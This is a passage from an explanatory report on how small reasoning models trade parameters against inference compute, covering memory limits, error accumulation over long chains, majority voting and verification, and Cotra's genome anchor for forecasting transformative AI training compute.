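These thresholds apply to those model families, whose small models were much weaker than their large ones. VibeThinker-3B and Limite 1B came out later and score far higher for their size, so they could be worth running at budgets where Qwen3-4B was not, although better training does not shrink their caches.

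Sparse attention uses fewer resources because it reads only the parts of the cache that seem most relevant to the next token. With it, the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models returned to the frontier over a wider range of budgets. A practical version matched the accuracy of ordinary attention with 8.6 times fewer resources. The penalty that Sadhukhan and colleagues found therefore comes partly from standard attention, which developers can change without adding parameters.

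*Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) similarly argues that work on test-time compute usually optimises arithmetic and neglects the rest of the system. Hardware ratings have begun to include more than arithmetic. An index from November 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compares chips for inference by memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second.

### One user and one small computer

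A personal device may handle only one request at a time, so the time spent reading the parameters can't be shared across requests. *EdgeReasoning* (Kubwimana and Huang, 2025) measured the time per token on Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and other machines that can read about 205 GB per second. An 8B model at two bytes per parameter takes up 16 GB, so reading it once takes at least 0.08 seconds. It took 0.10 seconds per token, compared with 0.024 for a 1.5B model and 0.19 for a 14B one.

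Smaller models generated each token faster here, and lengthening the text to 4,000 tokens slowed the 8B model by only about 3%. But generating tokens took over 99.5% of the time, so long reasoning was still slow. Even at 0.024 seconds per token, a 40,000-token answer would take 16 minutes.

Kubwimana and Huang tested DeepSeek's distilled models on MMLU-Redux, a set of 3,000 multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The 8B reasoner took 87 seconds per question, compared with 6.6 seconds for an ordinary Llama model of the same size, and scored 5.7 points higher. A 14B reasoner with a limit of 256 tokens did about as well as the 8B one in 21 seconds. The best choice depended on the time available:

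| Time allowed per question | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Under 5 seconds | 1.5B models |
| 15 to 30 seconds | Ordinary 8B models |
| Over 30 seconds | 14B reasoner |

Multiple-choice questions are where Boizard and colleagues found reasoning least worth its cost, so a mathematics test might have favoured the small reasoners more.

Running several attempts in parallel uses the device much more efficiently than running them one after another, because all the attempts can share each reading of the parameters. A 1.5B reasoner took 4,358 seconds to work through AIME 2024 one problem at a time, and 398 seconds with 30 problems at once. The cost, including electricity and wear on the hardware, fell from 30 cents to under 3 cents per million tokens. On such a device, a small model can make many moderate-length attempts in much less time than it needs for one chain of the same total length. For 128-token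 answers to the multiple-choice questions, Kubwimana and Huang found that 32 parallel attempts with majority voting raised accuracy by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. With 512 tokens, the gains levelled off after about four attempts.

### Exchange rates between training and inference

A small model that performs worse than a larger one at equal inference compute can still need less compute overall, since it takes less to train. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes a rule of thumb that Villalobos and Atkinson proposed in 2023. By their rule, a given technique can cut either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten.

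The rate at which inference compute can replace training compute depends on the technique. When answers are easy to check, as with a program that has to pass tests, repeated sampling can substitute for up to a 1,000-fold increase in training compute, but it takes up to a million times the inference compute. When answers are hard to check, it can substitute for only about a tenfold increase, using 28 times the inference compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a similar general rate, with ten times more inference compute often helping as much as three to ten times more pretraining. These rates come from work done in 2021 and 2023, before the current kind of reasoning model existed.

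In Ruiloba Portilla's estimate for MIRI, which uses recent models, those trained with about $10^{25}$ FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens for the whole GPQA-Diamond test to score 70%, while those trained with about $10^{24}$ FLOP needed 1.6 million. These token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, though Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25.

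The model with less training is probably smaller, though, so each of its tokens takes less compute. If parameter count grows with the square root of training compute, as is common when developers optimise for training compute alone, that model would have about a third as many parameters. It would then need four to five times as much inference compute, not 14 times, to reach the same score. On this estimate it would still score lower at equal inference compute, but it would need only a tenth of the training compute.

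The estimate is rough because each group mixes models from different developers and dates, and most closed models' training compute is a guess. Longer thinking can also replace training only up to a point. Scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, and the models with more training scored higher at any token budget. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* likewise says the trade works only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

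How much a developer should trade training compute against inference compute depends on how heavily people will use the model. Suppose training takes 1 unit of compute, and running the model over its lifetime takes 100. If a tenfold increase in training compute allows a tenfold cut in inference compute, training with 10 units would cut inference to 10 and the total from 101 to 20. Epoch AI concludes that developers should use roughly similar amounts of compute for each. A developer who expects heavy use therefore has a reason to train a small model for longer than would otherwise make sense.

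### Choosing size and number of attempts together

The usual guide to pretraining, the Chinchilla scaling law of 2022, recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. It asks how to get the best model for a given training budget and ignores how people will use it. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, extend it to models that make several attempts at each problem. One version of their train-to-test law chooses the parameter count $N$, the number of training tokens $D$ and the number of attempts $k$ to minimise

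$$E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}, \qquad 6ND \le C_{\text{train}}, \quad 2Nk \le C_{\text{inf}}.$$

The expression predicts the average of $-\log(\text{pass@}k)$ over the problems, so lower is better. $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{inf}}$ are the training and inference budgets, and the remaining constants come from experiments. Halving $N$ makes the model weaker in one respect, but the same budgets then allow twice as much training text and twice as many attempts. Chinchilla accounts only for the extra text, and including the extra attempts as well makes the best model smaller.

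Roberts and colleagues fitted the law to 106 models of 5 to 901 million parameters, and checked it by training small models for much longer than usual. With the same training and inference compute, a 37-million-parameter model solved 57.9% of a set of simple arithmetic reasoning problems, while the best model with a conventional amount of training, which had 901 million parameters, solved 18.4%. The inference compute allowed 27 attempts by the small model and only one by the large one. The small model was also trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter.

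The small, heavily trained models won on all eight tasks, including simple factual recall, although on some tasks both scores were close to zero. Fine-tuning reduced the advantage of long training but did not remove it. Developers of small models already train far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. Alibaba, for example, trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, which is 9,000 per parameter for the 4B model.

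This is indirect evidence about contest mathematics. Roberts and colleagues tested nothing above a billion parameters, and their tasks require short completions instead of long chains of thought. They also score by pass@k, so the law probably overstates the case for small models when no program can pick out the correct attempt and the user has to choose among 27 answers.

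## When does longer thinking stop helping a small model?

A small model needs less compute to generate each token, but this is useful only while its accuracy keeps rising as it generates more of them. It can use the extra tokens for one longer chain of thought or for many separate attempts. A longer chain gives the model more chances to catch mistakes, but also more chances to make them. Separate attempts don't inherit each other's mistakes, but they require a way to choose among the answers.

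### How small errors add up

Suppose a solution takes $n$ steps, a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the answer. The chance of success is then $p^n$. A model with $p = 0.99$ and one with $p = 0.999$ would score less than one percentage point apart on a test of single steps, but over 500 steps the first would succeed 0.7% of the time and the second 61% of the time.

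Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the longest task that a model can finish with probability $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For a 50% chance of success, this comes to 69 steps at $p = 0.99$ and 693 steps at $p = 0.999$.

The formula assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. If it corrects a share $r$ of its mistakes before later steps build on them, its success rate per step rises from $p$ to $p + (1-p)r$.

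| Share of mistakes repaired | Success over 500 steps, p = 0.99 (%) | Success over 500 steps, p = 0.999 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 60.6 |
| Half | 8.2 | 77.9 |
| Nine in ten | 60.6 | 95.1 |

Repairing nine mistakes in ten is thus as good as making a tenth as many.

Checking can also do damage, because a model may "correct" a step that was right. If the model with $p = 0.99$ repairs nine mistakes in ten but also spoils one correct step in a hundred, its success rate per step is 98.9%, slightly lower than with no checking, and it finishes 500 steps only 0.4% of the time. Correct steps outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so even this low rate of false alarms spoils more steps than checking repairs.

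### Does accuracy really fall exponentially?

*When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general version of this rule. It defines a problem's complexity $\kappa$ as the minimum number of elementary steps needed to solve it, and suggests that an ideal reasoning model's accuracy is $e^{-\lambda\kappa}$. If every step succeeds independently with probability $p$, then $\lambda = -\ln p$ and the law reduces to $p^n$.

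Nobody can compute $\kappa$ for an ordinary problem, so the researchers tested two consequences of the law. First, accuracy should fall as complexity rises. They wrote 40 questions in mathematics, science, language and code, each in 30 versions that repeat the same operation from one to 30 times. Accuracy fell fairly steadily with the number of repetitions for all 11 models, though least regularly for DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model.

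The law also predicts that accuracies multiply, so a model that solves one question 80% of the time and an unrelated one 70% of the time should solve both together 56% of the time. The models did not behave this way when the researchers joined pairs of MATH-500 questions. Across models, the average error in the predicted log accuracy ranged from about half the size of the prediction to more than twice its size, and the same 1.5B model did worst. The researchers took only eight samples per question, so chance probably accounts for some of the error. Still, exponential decay is better seen as a rough guide than as a measured law.

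### Mistakes that breed mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on a long task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. At first, the models did this without any written reasoning.

All the models except the two 4B ones were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Its accuracy per turn must have dropped along the way, because it started close to 100%, and a constant accuracy would have to be about 95% to produce that result.

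To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. The more wrong totals they inserted, the more often the models made new mistakes at turn 100. A language model learns to continue text in the way it began, so a history full of errors makes another error more likely. Larger models performed better with a long, error-free history, but inserted errors still affected them.

Training in reasoning removed this effect. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were right or wrong. Larger models still lasted longer when each turn required ten additions.

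Telling a model to check its work was no substitute. The Gemma models did better at first, then ran out of room for text because the checks were too long. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

### Voting on every step

If a task divides into small steps, a system can correct errors at each one. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. A separate model call handles each move, without the history of earlier calls. The system repeats the call until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, where all wrong votes go to the same rival, the right answer wins with probability

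$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

If a model gets a step right with probability $p = 0.99$ on each call, and is called until one answer leads by two votes, the step succeeds 99.99% of the time and a 500-step task succeeds 95% of the time. This takes only about two calls per step. Meyerson and colleagues used relatively small models with no reasoning training to complete more than a million moves without an error.

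The method requires someone to divide the task into steps beforehand, and it fails at any step where a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. The division is easy for the Towers of Hanoi because the strategy is known, but finding the steps is most of the work in a competition problem.

Voting also seems to help less when the model can see its earlier mistakes. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that voting at each turn barely helped Gemma 3 12B, but hiding all but the most recent turns helped considerably.

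### More tokens in one chain

To plot one model's accuracy against the length of its reasoning, researchers usually cut the reasoning short or prevent it from ending. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, did both with DeepSeek's distilled models of 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. Whenever a model generated the marker that ends its reasoning, they replaced it with "Wait".

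In every case, accuracy rose and then fell. In one, it rose from 82.2% with 385 tokens to 87.3% with 1,100, then fell to 70.3% with about 16,000. Ghosal and colleagues found that the 1.5B model's answers became more varied as it kept thinking. They suggest that some variety helps a model escape a wrong first idea, but too much leads it to abandon right ones.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, report a later peak for a 32B distilled model on 60 AIME problems. The model scored 37.8% with 2,000 tokens, 53.8% with 8,000, 55.8% with 12,000 and 54.9% with 16,000. The gains clearly shrink, but the final drop equals only about half a problem. That drop also doesn't match their count of changed answers from 12,000 tokens on, which has 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right, a net loss of 55 right answers on a 60-problem test.

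Both experiments push models past the point where they would normally stop, so they don't show that small models in general cannot use long chains. Limite 1B does very well on AIME with answers about twice as long as the longest in either experiment. The length at which accuracy peaks depends on how the model learned to reason and on the problem. On MATH-500, Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at around 1,000 to 1,500 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 to 8,000 for the hardest.

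Asking for longer reasoning may have no effect. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), models largely ignored the token budget in their instructions, and a request for 256 tokens produced 433. Qwen3-8B scored 92.0% at one end of the budget range and 89.3% at the other, a difference within the noise.

Some tasks need very little reasoning. *Brief Is Better* (2026) tested a model on choosing the right software function from a list. Thirty-two tokens of reasoning improved its accuracy by 45% relative to answering directly, but with 256 tokens it did worse than with none. By contrast, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high as reasoning grew longer, and fell only on tasks designed to reveal harm from longer reasoning.

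A model can also reach the right answer and then abandon it. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after each line and made the model answer immediately. They worked mainly with models that read images as well as text. One of these, ThinkLite-VL, scored 75.1% on a multiple-choice test when it finished normally, and would have scored 84.3% if it had stopped the first time its answer was right.

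Stopping the model at that point requires the answer key, and the higher figure also counts lucky guesses made along the way. Caldarella and colleagues argue that guessing isn't the main cause, because models abandoned right answers more often on open-ended questions, where a guess is less likely to be right. Ordinary rules for stopping early saved many tokens but did not prevent models from abandoning right answers.

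### Shorter chains with higher scores

Training can raise a model's accuracy and shorten its reasoning at the same time. Jiang and colleagues trained DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model with R3, their method of mixing stored attempts into reinforcement learning. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.1% to 47.5%, while its average answer shrank from 12,270 tokens to 7,574.

| Version of the 1.5B model | AIME 2024 (%) | Average tokens |
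|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 28.1 | 12,270 |
| L1-Max | 24.6 | 3,788 |
| ThinkPrune | 23.7 | 5,208 |
| R3 | 47.5 | 7,574 |
| DeepScaleR | 38.5 | 8,888 |
| JustRL | 53.5 | 9,183 |

When Jiang and colleagues removed the stored attempts from R3, the score fell to 35.6%, so much of the improvement came from the better training signal. R3 also gives correct answers a bonus that shrinks as they get longer, but brevity alone did not produce the gain, since L1-Max and ThinkPrune cut far more tokens and lost accuracy. Some of the shortening may also result from the higher accuracy, because a model that has found the answer can stop, while one that hasn't may keep going until it reaches the limit.

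Jiang and colleagues picked out the hardest problems, which the original model had solved at most once in 16 attempts. They then raised the length limit in stages from 4,000 tokens to 64,000, but some of these problems remained unsolved at every limit.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues improved the same 1.5B model by changing how it distributes its reasoning. They fine-tuned it on correct solutions in which the answer to a two-part question was about as long as the answers to its parts combined. Its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 47.6% to 52.4%. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen correct solutions from the same teacher model raised the average only to 49.3%.

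### Many attempts and a majority vote

Making several separate attempts at a problem avoids relying on a single chain of reasoning, which can drift off course. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, Ghosal and colleagues got up to 22% higher accuracy by taking a majority vote over several shorter attempts than by extending one chain. The single chain was a weak baseline, though, because they had forced the model to continue past the point where it would have stopped.

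A majority vote amplifies whatever the model already tends to answer. If a problem has only two plausible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time, a vote over 15 attempts is right 79% of the time, and a vote over 101 attempts is right 98% of the time. If the model picks the right answer only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 21% and 2%.

On mathematics contest problems, a model's wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the right answer can win a vote among its attempts with much less than half the votes. If 30% of the attempts are right, the right answer will win a large enough vote as long as no single wrong answer reaches 30%. But if 40% of the attempts give the same wrong answer, a large vote reduces the chance of success from 30% to almost zero.

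*Odds Law* describes the general limit. The 2026 paper shows that if the votes share a cause of error and have a correlation of $\gamma$, then $n$ of them are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent votes, measured by how much the vote share varies. With $\gamma = 0.1$, 32 attempts are worth about eight, and no number of attempts is worth more than ten. For a single model, the shared cause could be a phrase in the problem that it misreads every time.

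Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 recent contest questions to three open reasoning models, the smallest with 8 billion parameters. A majority vote over 16 attempts was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one attempt was right 87.7% of the time. A perfect judge of the 16 answers could therefore gain about nine points over the vote, but could not help on the remaining 12% of questions, where all 16 attempts were wrong.

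Eight more attempts by the same model rarely changed the result, but having it write programs worked better. Ma and Zhang had the model write eight programs to compute the answer, ran them, and replaced the answer chosen by the original vote if at least six programs agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.6 answers per hundred questions and made no correct answers wrong. They caution that they did not separate the effect of running the code from other possible causes, and a program that runs properly may still solve the wrong problem.

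Another remedy is to train a model to read all the attempts and combine them, as *The Majority is not always right* (2025) proposes for cases where the correct solutions are in the minority.

### Claim-level reliability assessment

VibeThinker-3B's highest scores come from this procedure, the weighted vote over 32 solutions to each problem. Xu and colleagues have the model extract five claims from each solution, chosen because the solution depends on them. The model then tries to confirm or refute each claim, giving a verdict $v$ of 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it fails. The weight of a solution is

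$$r = \left(\frac{v_1+v_2+v_3+v_4+v_5}{5}\right)^5,$$

and the answer with the largest total weight wins.

Because of the fifth power, a single failed claim sharply reduces a solution's weight. A solution with five sound claims out of five has a weight of 1, one with four has 0.33, and one with three has 0.08. Suppose 20 solutions agree on a wrong answer with three sound claims each, and five reach the right answer with four each. The wrong answer gets a total weight of 1.56 and the right one 1.64, so the right answer wins. If the model approved every claim, all the weights would be 1 and the procedure would be an ordinary majority vote.

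The procedure adds 2.8 points on AIME 2026, 6.1 on HMMT 2025 (to 95.4%) and 4.2 on IMO-AnswerBench (to 80.6%), averaged over eight full runs. Xu and colleagues' main results don't include a plain majority vote over the same 32 attempts, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from checking the claims.

The model has to write 32 full solutions and judge 160 claims per problem. At 20,000 tokens per solution, the solutions alone take 640,000 tokens. On AIME 2026, the 31 extra solutions and all the checks raise the score by slightly less than one problem out of 30. Checking short claims does take fewer tokens than rereading every solution in full.

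### When there is no cheap check

Extra attempts help most when a program can test them, as with code and Lean proofs. Without such a check, a small model has to rely on agreement between its attempts or on its own confidence, and both can be unreliable.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled 64 answers to each GPQA-Diamond question from two models that were not trained to reason at length, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Compared with a single attempt, choosing the most common answer raised Qwen's average score from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama's from 27.3% to 31.3%. But it made a right answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

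Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions, because the gains are larger than the losses. A question the model answers correctly 20% of the time loses 20 points if the vote picks a wrong answer, while one it answers correctly 45% of the time gains 55 points if the vote picks the right answer.

Voting only on the questions where it helps requires identifying them, and Bahuguna found no way to do that with little compute. Even on the questions where attempts agreed most, Qwen's most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%. A rule that used agreement to decide when to vote did no better than voting on every question.

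Confidence didn't help either. Bahuguna measured it as how much more probable Qwen's chosen answer was than the next-best option. Across the whole test, right answers were somewhat more likely to come with high confidence, but among different attempts at the same question, confidence did not detectably differ between right and wrong answers. Even when an attempt disagreed with the most common answer, Qwen typically favoured the option it chose by odds of more than 700 million to one.

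Models trained to reason might be better at judging their own attempts. Bahuguna tried to test three of them but could not on hosted services with a small budget. VibeThinker-3B's claim checks add 2.7 points on the same questions. A small reasoning model may therefore be able to recognise some of its better attempts outside mathematics, though part of that gain could come from voting alone.

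## What does the genome anchor assume about parameters and computation?

A small model that reasons for longer does more computation with the same parameters. The genome anchor assumes a far higher ratio of computation to parameters. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) assumes that a transformative model has one parameter for each byte of the human genome, or 750 million, and does roughly as much computation per second as a human brain. She estimates the computation needed to train it from these two numbers and an assumption about how the model learns.

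### From 750 million parameters to a training cost

Cotra's formula is

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}.$$

$F$ is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second. $H$ is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds that pass before one training example shows how well the model did. $P$ is the number of parameters, and $K$ and $\alpha$ determine how many examples a model of that size needs.

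A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human does in one second. People read three or four words a second, so for a language model it is the time taken to process that many words. Epoch AI quotes an example from Cotra in which a model runs on 1,000 times as many FLOP per second as a brain but also reads 1,000 times as fast, so its $F$ is about the same as a human's.

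Cotra sets $F$ at $10^{16}$, ten times her estimate for the brain. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, she explained that the brain estimate comes from a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. It counts one to ten FLOP each time a synapse fires, about once a second. A transformative model might need only a tenth of the brain's computing power, since it wouldn't have to do everything a person does. But human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude less efficient than evolved ones, so overall she multiplies the brain estimate by ten.

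For $H$, she spreads her estimate evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 32 subjective years, with a midpoint of about 5.5 years, or $1.7 \times 10^8$ seconds.

For $P$, she allows about three orders of magnitude either side of 750 million, or about 750,000 to 750 billion parameters. This range includes both DeepSeek V3.2 and Limite 1B.

Cotra estimated $K$ and $\alpha$ as probability distributions in Part 2 of her report and used $K = 1{,}700$ and $\alpha = 0.8$ in a worked example in Part 3. The table uses these values to compare the genome anchor with the long-horizon neural-network hypothesis, which also assumes brain-like computation but gives the model as many parameters as an ordinary network of that power would have.

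| Quantity | Genome anchor | Long-horizon neural network |
|---|---|---|
| $F$, FLOP per subjective second | $10^{16}$ | $10^{16}$ |
| $H$, subjective seconds per example | $1.7 \times 10^8$ (5.5 years) | $3.2 \times 10^7$ (1 year) |
| $P$, parameters | $7.5 \times 10^8$ | $3 \times 10^{14}$ |
| $KP^{\alpha}$, number of examples | $2.1 \times 10^{10}$ | $6.5 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Training FLOP from these values | $4 \times 10^{34}$ | $2 \times 10^{38}$ |
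| Cotra's median | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | $10^{38}$ |

For the genome anchor, the product is about 12 times Cotra's median. Her median corresponds to 1.7 billion examples, or 2.3 per parameter, whereas $K = 1{,}700$ gives 28 per parameter. The formula reproduces her median of $3 \times 10^{33}$ if $K$ is about 140. She ran the calculation with a range for every input, so the central values need not multiply exactly to her median, but a factor of 12 is a large discrepancy. She released the report in the post *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she warned that the quantitative estimates were "very much in flux".

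The later Chinchilla scaling law, with 20 examples per parameter, would raise the estimate to $2.6 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP. Chinchilla showed developers how to get a better model from the same compute by training a smaller model on more data, but a biological anchor fixes the number of parameters in advance, so only the data requirement changes. A comment on *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* gives this explanation for the same increase in the neural-network hypotheses.

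*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) tested some of the formula's assumptions. The exponents for reinforcement learning were similar to those for generative models, but the coefficients varied by orders of magnitude. A model that plays the video game Dota 2 needs about 2,000 times as much training as a model of the same size that recognises handwritten digits. The number of samples needed was a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon length. Once the horizon is long enough, doubling it nearly doubles the training, as Cotra's formula requires. But she applies this relation to horizons of years, while a game of Dota 2 takes about 20 minutes.

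### Why 300 trillion parameters take more training

Cotra estimates the parameter count of an ordinary network with brain-like computation from how often it uses each parameter. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass (one run through all the layers). She expects a model working at human speed to need 0.1 to 10 passes a second, based on how fast synapses fire and how fast people speak and react. That gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a network with $F = 10^{16}$ would have between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ parameters. She favours the lower end of this range because developers have a reason to use fewer parameters, and settles on $3 \times 10^{14}$, slightly below her figure for the synapses in a human brain.

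This network has 400,000 times as many parameters as the genome anchor's model. With $\alpha = 0.8$, it needs about 30,000 times as many examples. Its typical horizon is one year instead of 5.5, so training takes about 5,500 times as much computation in all. Cotra's medians differ by a larger factor, about 33,000.

The genome anchor is also less sensitive to the exponent. If researchers know exactly how much data a one-billion-parameter model needs, changing $\alpha$ from 0.8 to 1 raises the data estimate for a model with 300 trillion parameters about twelvefold, but hardly changes the estimate for one with 750 million. Cotra gives this as one reason her range for the genome anchor is narrower.

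### What evolution had to find

A genome of 750 million bytes is far too small to list the strengths of $10^{14}$ or more synapses. Evolution therefore searched among compact genomes that build large brains, not among all possible large brains. The genome anchor rests on the intuition that human researchers might be able to search a similarly small space.

The long horizon comes from the same comparison. Cotra thinks a transformative model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, which the systems of 2020 could not do. DeepMind's AlphaStar, for instance, trained on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, while professional players train for a few years. Her best guess is that natural selection tuned the ability to learn over many generations. The feedback on a genome is whether the animal survives and reproduces, so each example takes a generation. Epoch AI adds that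 this sparse feedback is why the genome anchor, unlike the neural-network hypotheses, has no short-horizon version.

Cotra told Filan that the genome anchor is conceptually halfway between the lifetime and evolution anchors. The lifetime anchor assumes that researchers can write down the learning algorithm a baby is born with, so training resembles one childhood. The evolution anchor assumes that they have to repeat all of evolution's work to find that algorithm. The genome anchor assumes that they still have to find it, but can search about as efficiently as they now search for the weights of an ordinary network.

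| Hypothesis | Median training FLOP | Cotra's probability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | $10^{28}$ | 5 |
| Short-horizon neural network | $10^{31}$ | 20 |
| Genome anchor | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 10 |
| Medium-horizon neural network | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30 |
| Long-horizon neural network | $10^{38}$ | 15 |
| Evolution anchor | $10^{41}$ | 10 |
| More than any of these | – | 10 |

These figures are for the algorithms of 2020, and Cotra expected the requirements to fall as algorithms improved. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, algorithms improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she forecast.

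### A small model, or a small share of the training

Cotra reads the hypothesis in two ways, and only the literal reading requires a small model. On that reading, researchers in 2020 could have designed a transformative model with about 750 million parameters if they had spent two to five years trying.

Alternatively, the model could be an ordinary, very large network, and the genome could indicate how much of its training must consist of long examples. It might learn most of what it needs, such as grammar or quick reactions, from short examples. Only a "hard core" of behaviour, about as large as the genome's information content, would require examples that last for years.

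The network with 300 trillion parameters needs $6.5 \times 10^{14}$ examples. If 21 billion of them, the number the formula gives for 750 million parameters, last 5.5 years each and the rest last one second, only one example in 30,000 is long. The short examples take $6.5 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP in total and the long ones take $3.7 \times 10^{34}$, so training takes almost the same amount of computation as for a model with 750 million parameters.

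The genome anchor's compute estimate could therefore be right even if the transformative model were enormous. In that case, the contest scores of VibeThinker-3B and Limite 1B would have little bearing on it. The scores are relevant mainly to the literal reading, in which a transformative model has 750 million parameters. Cotra finds that reading much less plausible. Her 10% is based largely on the idea that the genome limits the amount of long-horizon training, so she presumably gave the literal reading a lower probability.

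### Cotra's objections

Her main objection to the literal reading is the ratio of computation to parameters. Dividing $10^{16}$ by 750 million gives 13 million FLOP per parameter in every subjective second. An ordinary language model with 750 million parameters performs about 1.5 billion FLOP per token, leaving out attention. It would have to process nearly seven million tokens in each subjective second to reach $10^{16}$. (How many of a reasoning model's tokens belong in one subjective second is a question of its own.)

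Some programs have a high ratio of computation to parameters. Cotra mentions the chess computer Deep Blue, which combined heavy computation with a modest number of learned values for judging positions, but her point is that people usually regard it as a conventional program, not a machine-learning model. Researchers can build an ordinary neural network with little understanding of how brains work. If they cut its parameters by a factor of about a million, it would be much closer to hand-written software, and they would have to supply far more of the design themselves.

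HyperNEAT, a method Filan brought up in the interview, shows what a genome-like design could look like. A small network receives the positions of two neurons in a larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair lets a few parameters generate a very large network. Filan likes the idea but said it does not seem to work well. Cotra had the same impression after looking into attempts at related two-stage methods, including neural architecture search, in which a program looks for good network designs.

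She also argues that if such designs were easy to find, researchers would already have been using them, because a model with fewer parameters needs less training data. This is good evidence that no easy design was available in 2020, but weaker evidence against a difficult one, which might require understanding how the genome directs brain development or finding an equally effective substitute. Even then, gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting parameters, might search among such designs poorly and need many more examples per parameter.

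Her remaining objection applies to both readings. If either were correct, she writes, there should have been more impressive results by 2020 in meta-learning, which means training a model to become a better learner. Mice have about as many base pairs in their DNA as humans do, so a model based on the mouse genome would also have 750 million parameters. Its $F$ would be far lower, and Cotra uses $10^{11}$. Suppose the goal is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person can, and that training takes one example of one subjective hour per parameter. The total is

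$$10^{11} \times 3{,}600 \times 7.5 \times 10^{8} = 2.7 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Cotra gives the price as $2.25 million, though her rate of $10^{17}$ FLOP per dollar makes it $2.7 million. Many companies could have paid that in 2020, but nobody had such a model despite various attempts, which she calls "substantial evidence" against the hypothesis. She estimates that an ordinary network with the same ability would have three billion parameters and need $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, or $200 million, so it was no surprise that nobody had one.

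However, the two estimates use different rules for data. The ordinary network gets about 22 examples per parameter, while the genome-sized one gets one per parameter. If both follow $K = 1{,}700$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, the genome-sized model takes $7.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and costs $77 million, roughly a third as much as the ordinary one. The absence of such a model, which has no obvious commercial use, is much weaker evidence if training it costs $77 million than if it costs $3 million.

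### Bytes and parameters

The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each takes one of four values, or two bits, so the whole genome fits in about 750 million bytes. Cotra assigns one parameter to each byte for simplicity. She notes that a more careful version would ask what fraction of the genome concerns the brain, and how human-designed architectures compare with it.

At the usual 16 bits per parameter, a 1B model takes up 2 GB, well over twice the genome's 0.75 GB. At 4 bits per parameter, the same model takes up 0.5 GB, less than the genome. Both versions have one billion parameters, so whether a model is "larger than the genome" depends on the unit of measurement.

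A file can also be much larger than the information it holds. The table shows how many parameters match the genome under each rule, including rules based on the storage capacities that Morris et al. and Allen-Zhu and Li measured.

| What matches the genome | Parameters |
|---|---|
| File size at 16 bits per parameter | 375 million |
| Cotra's rule, one parameter per byte | 750 million |
| File size at 4 bits per parameter | 1.5 billion |
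| Stored random data, 3.6 bits per parameter | 1.7 billion |
| Stored facts, 2 bits per parameter | 3 billion |

The choice of rule makes little difference to the forecast. The results span a factor of eight, while Cotra's range extends three orders of magnitude either way. Increasing the parameter count from 750 million to three billion only triples the estimated training computation.

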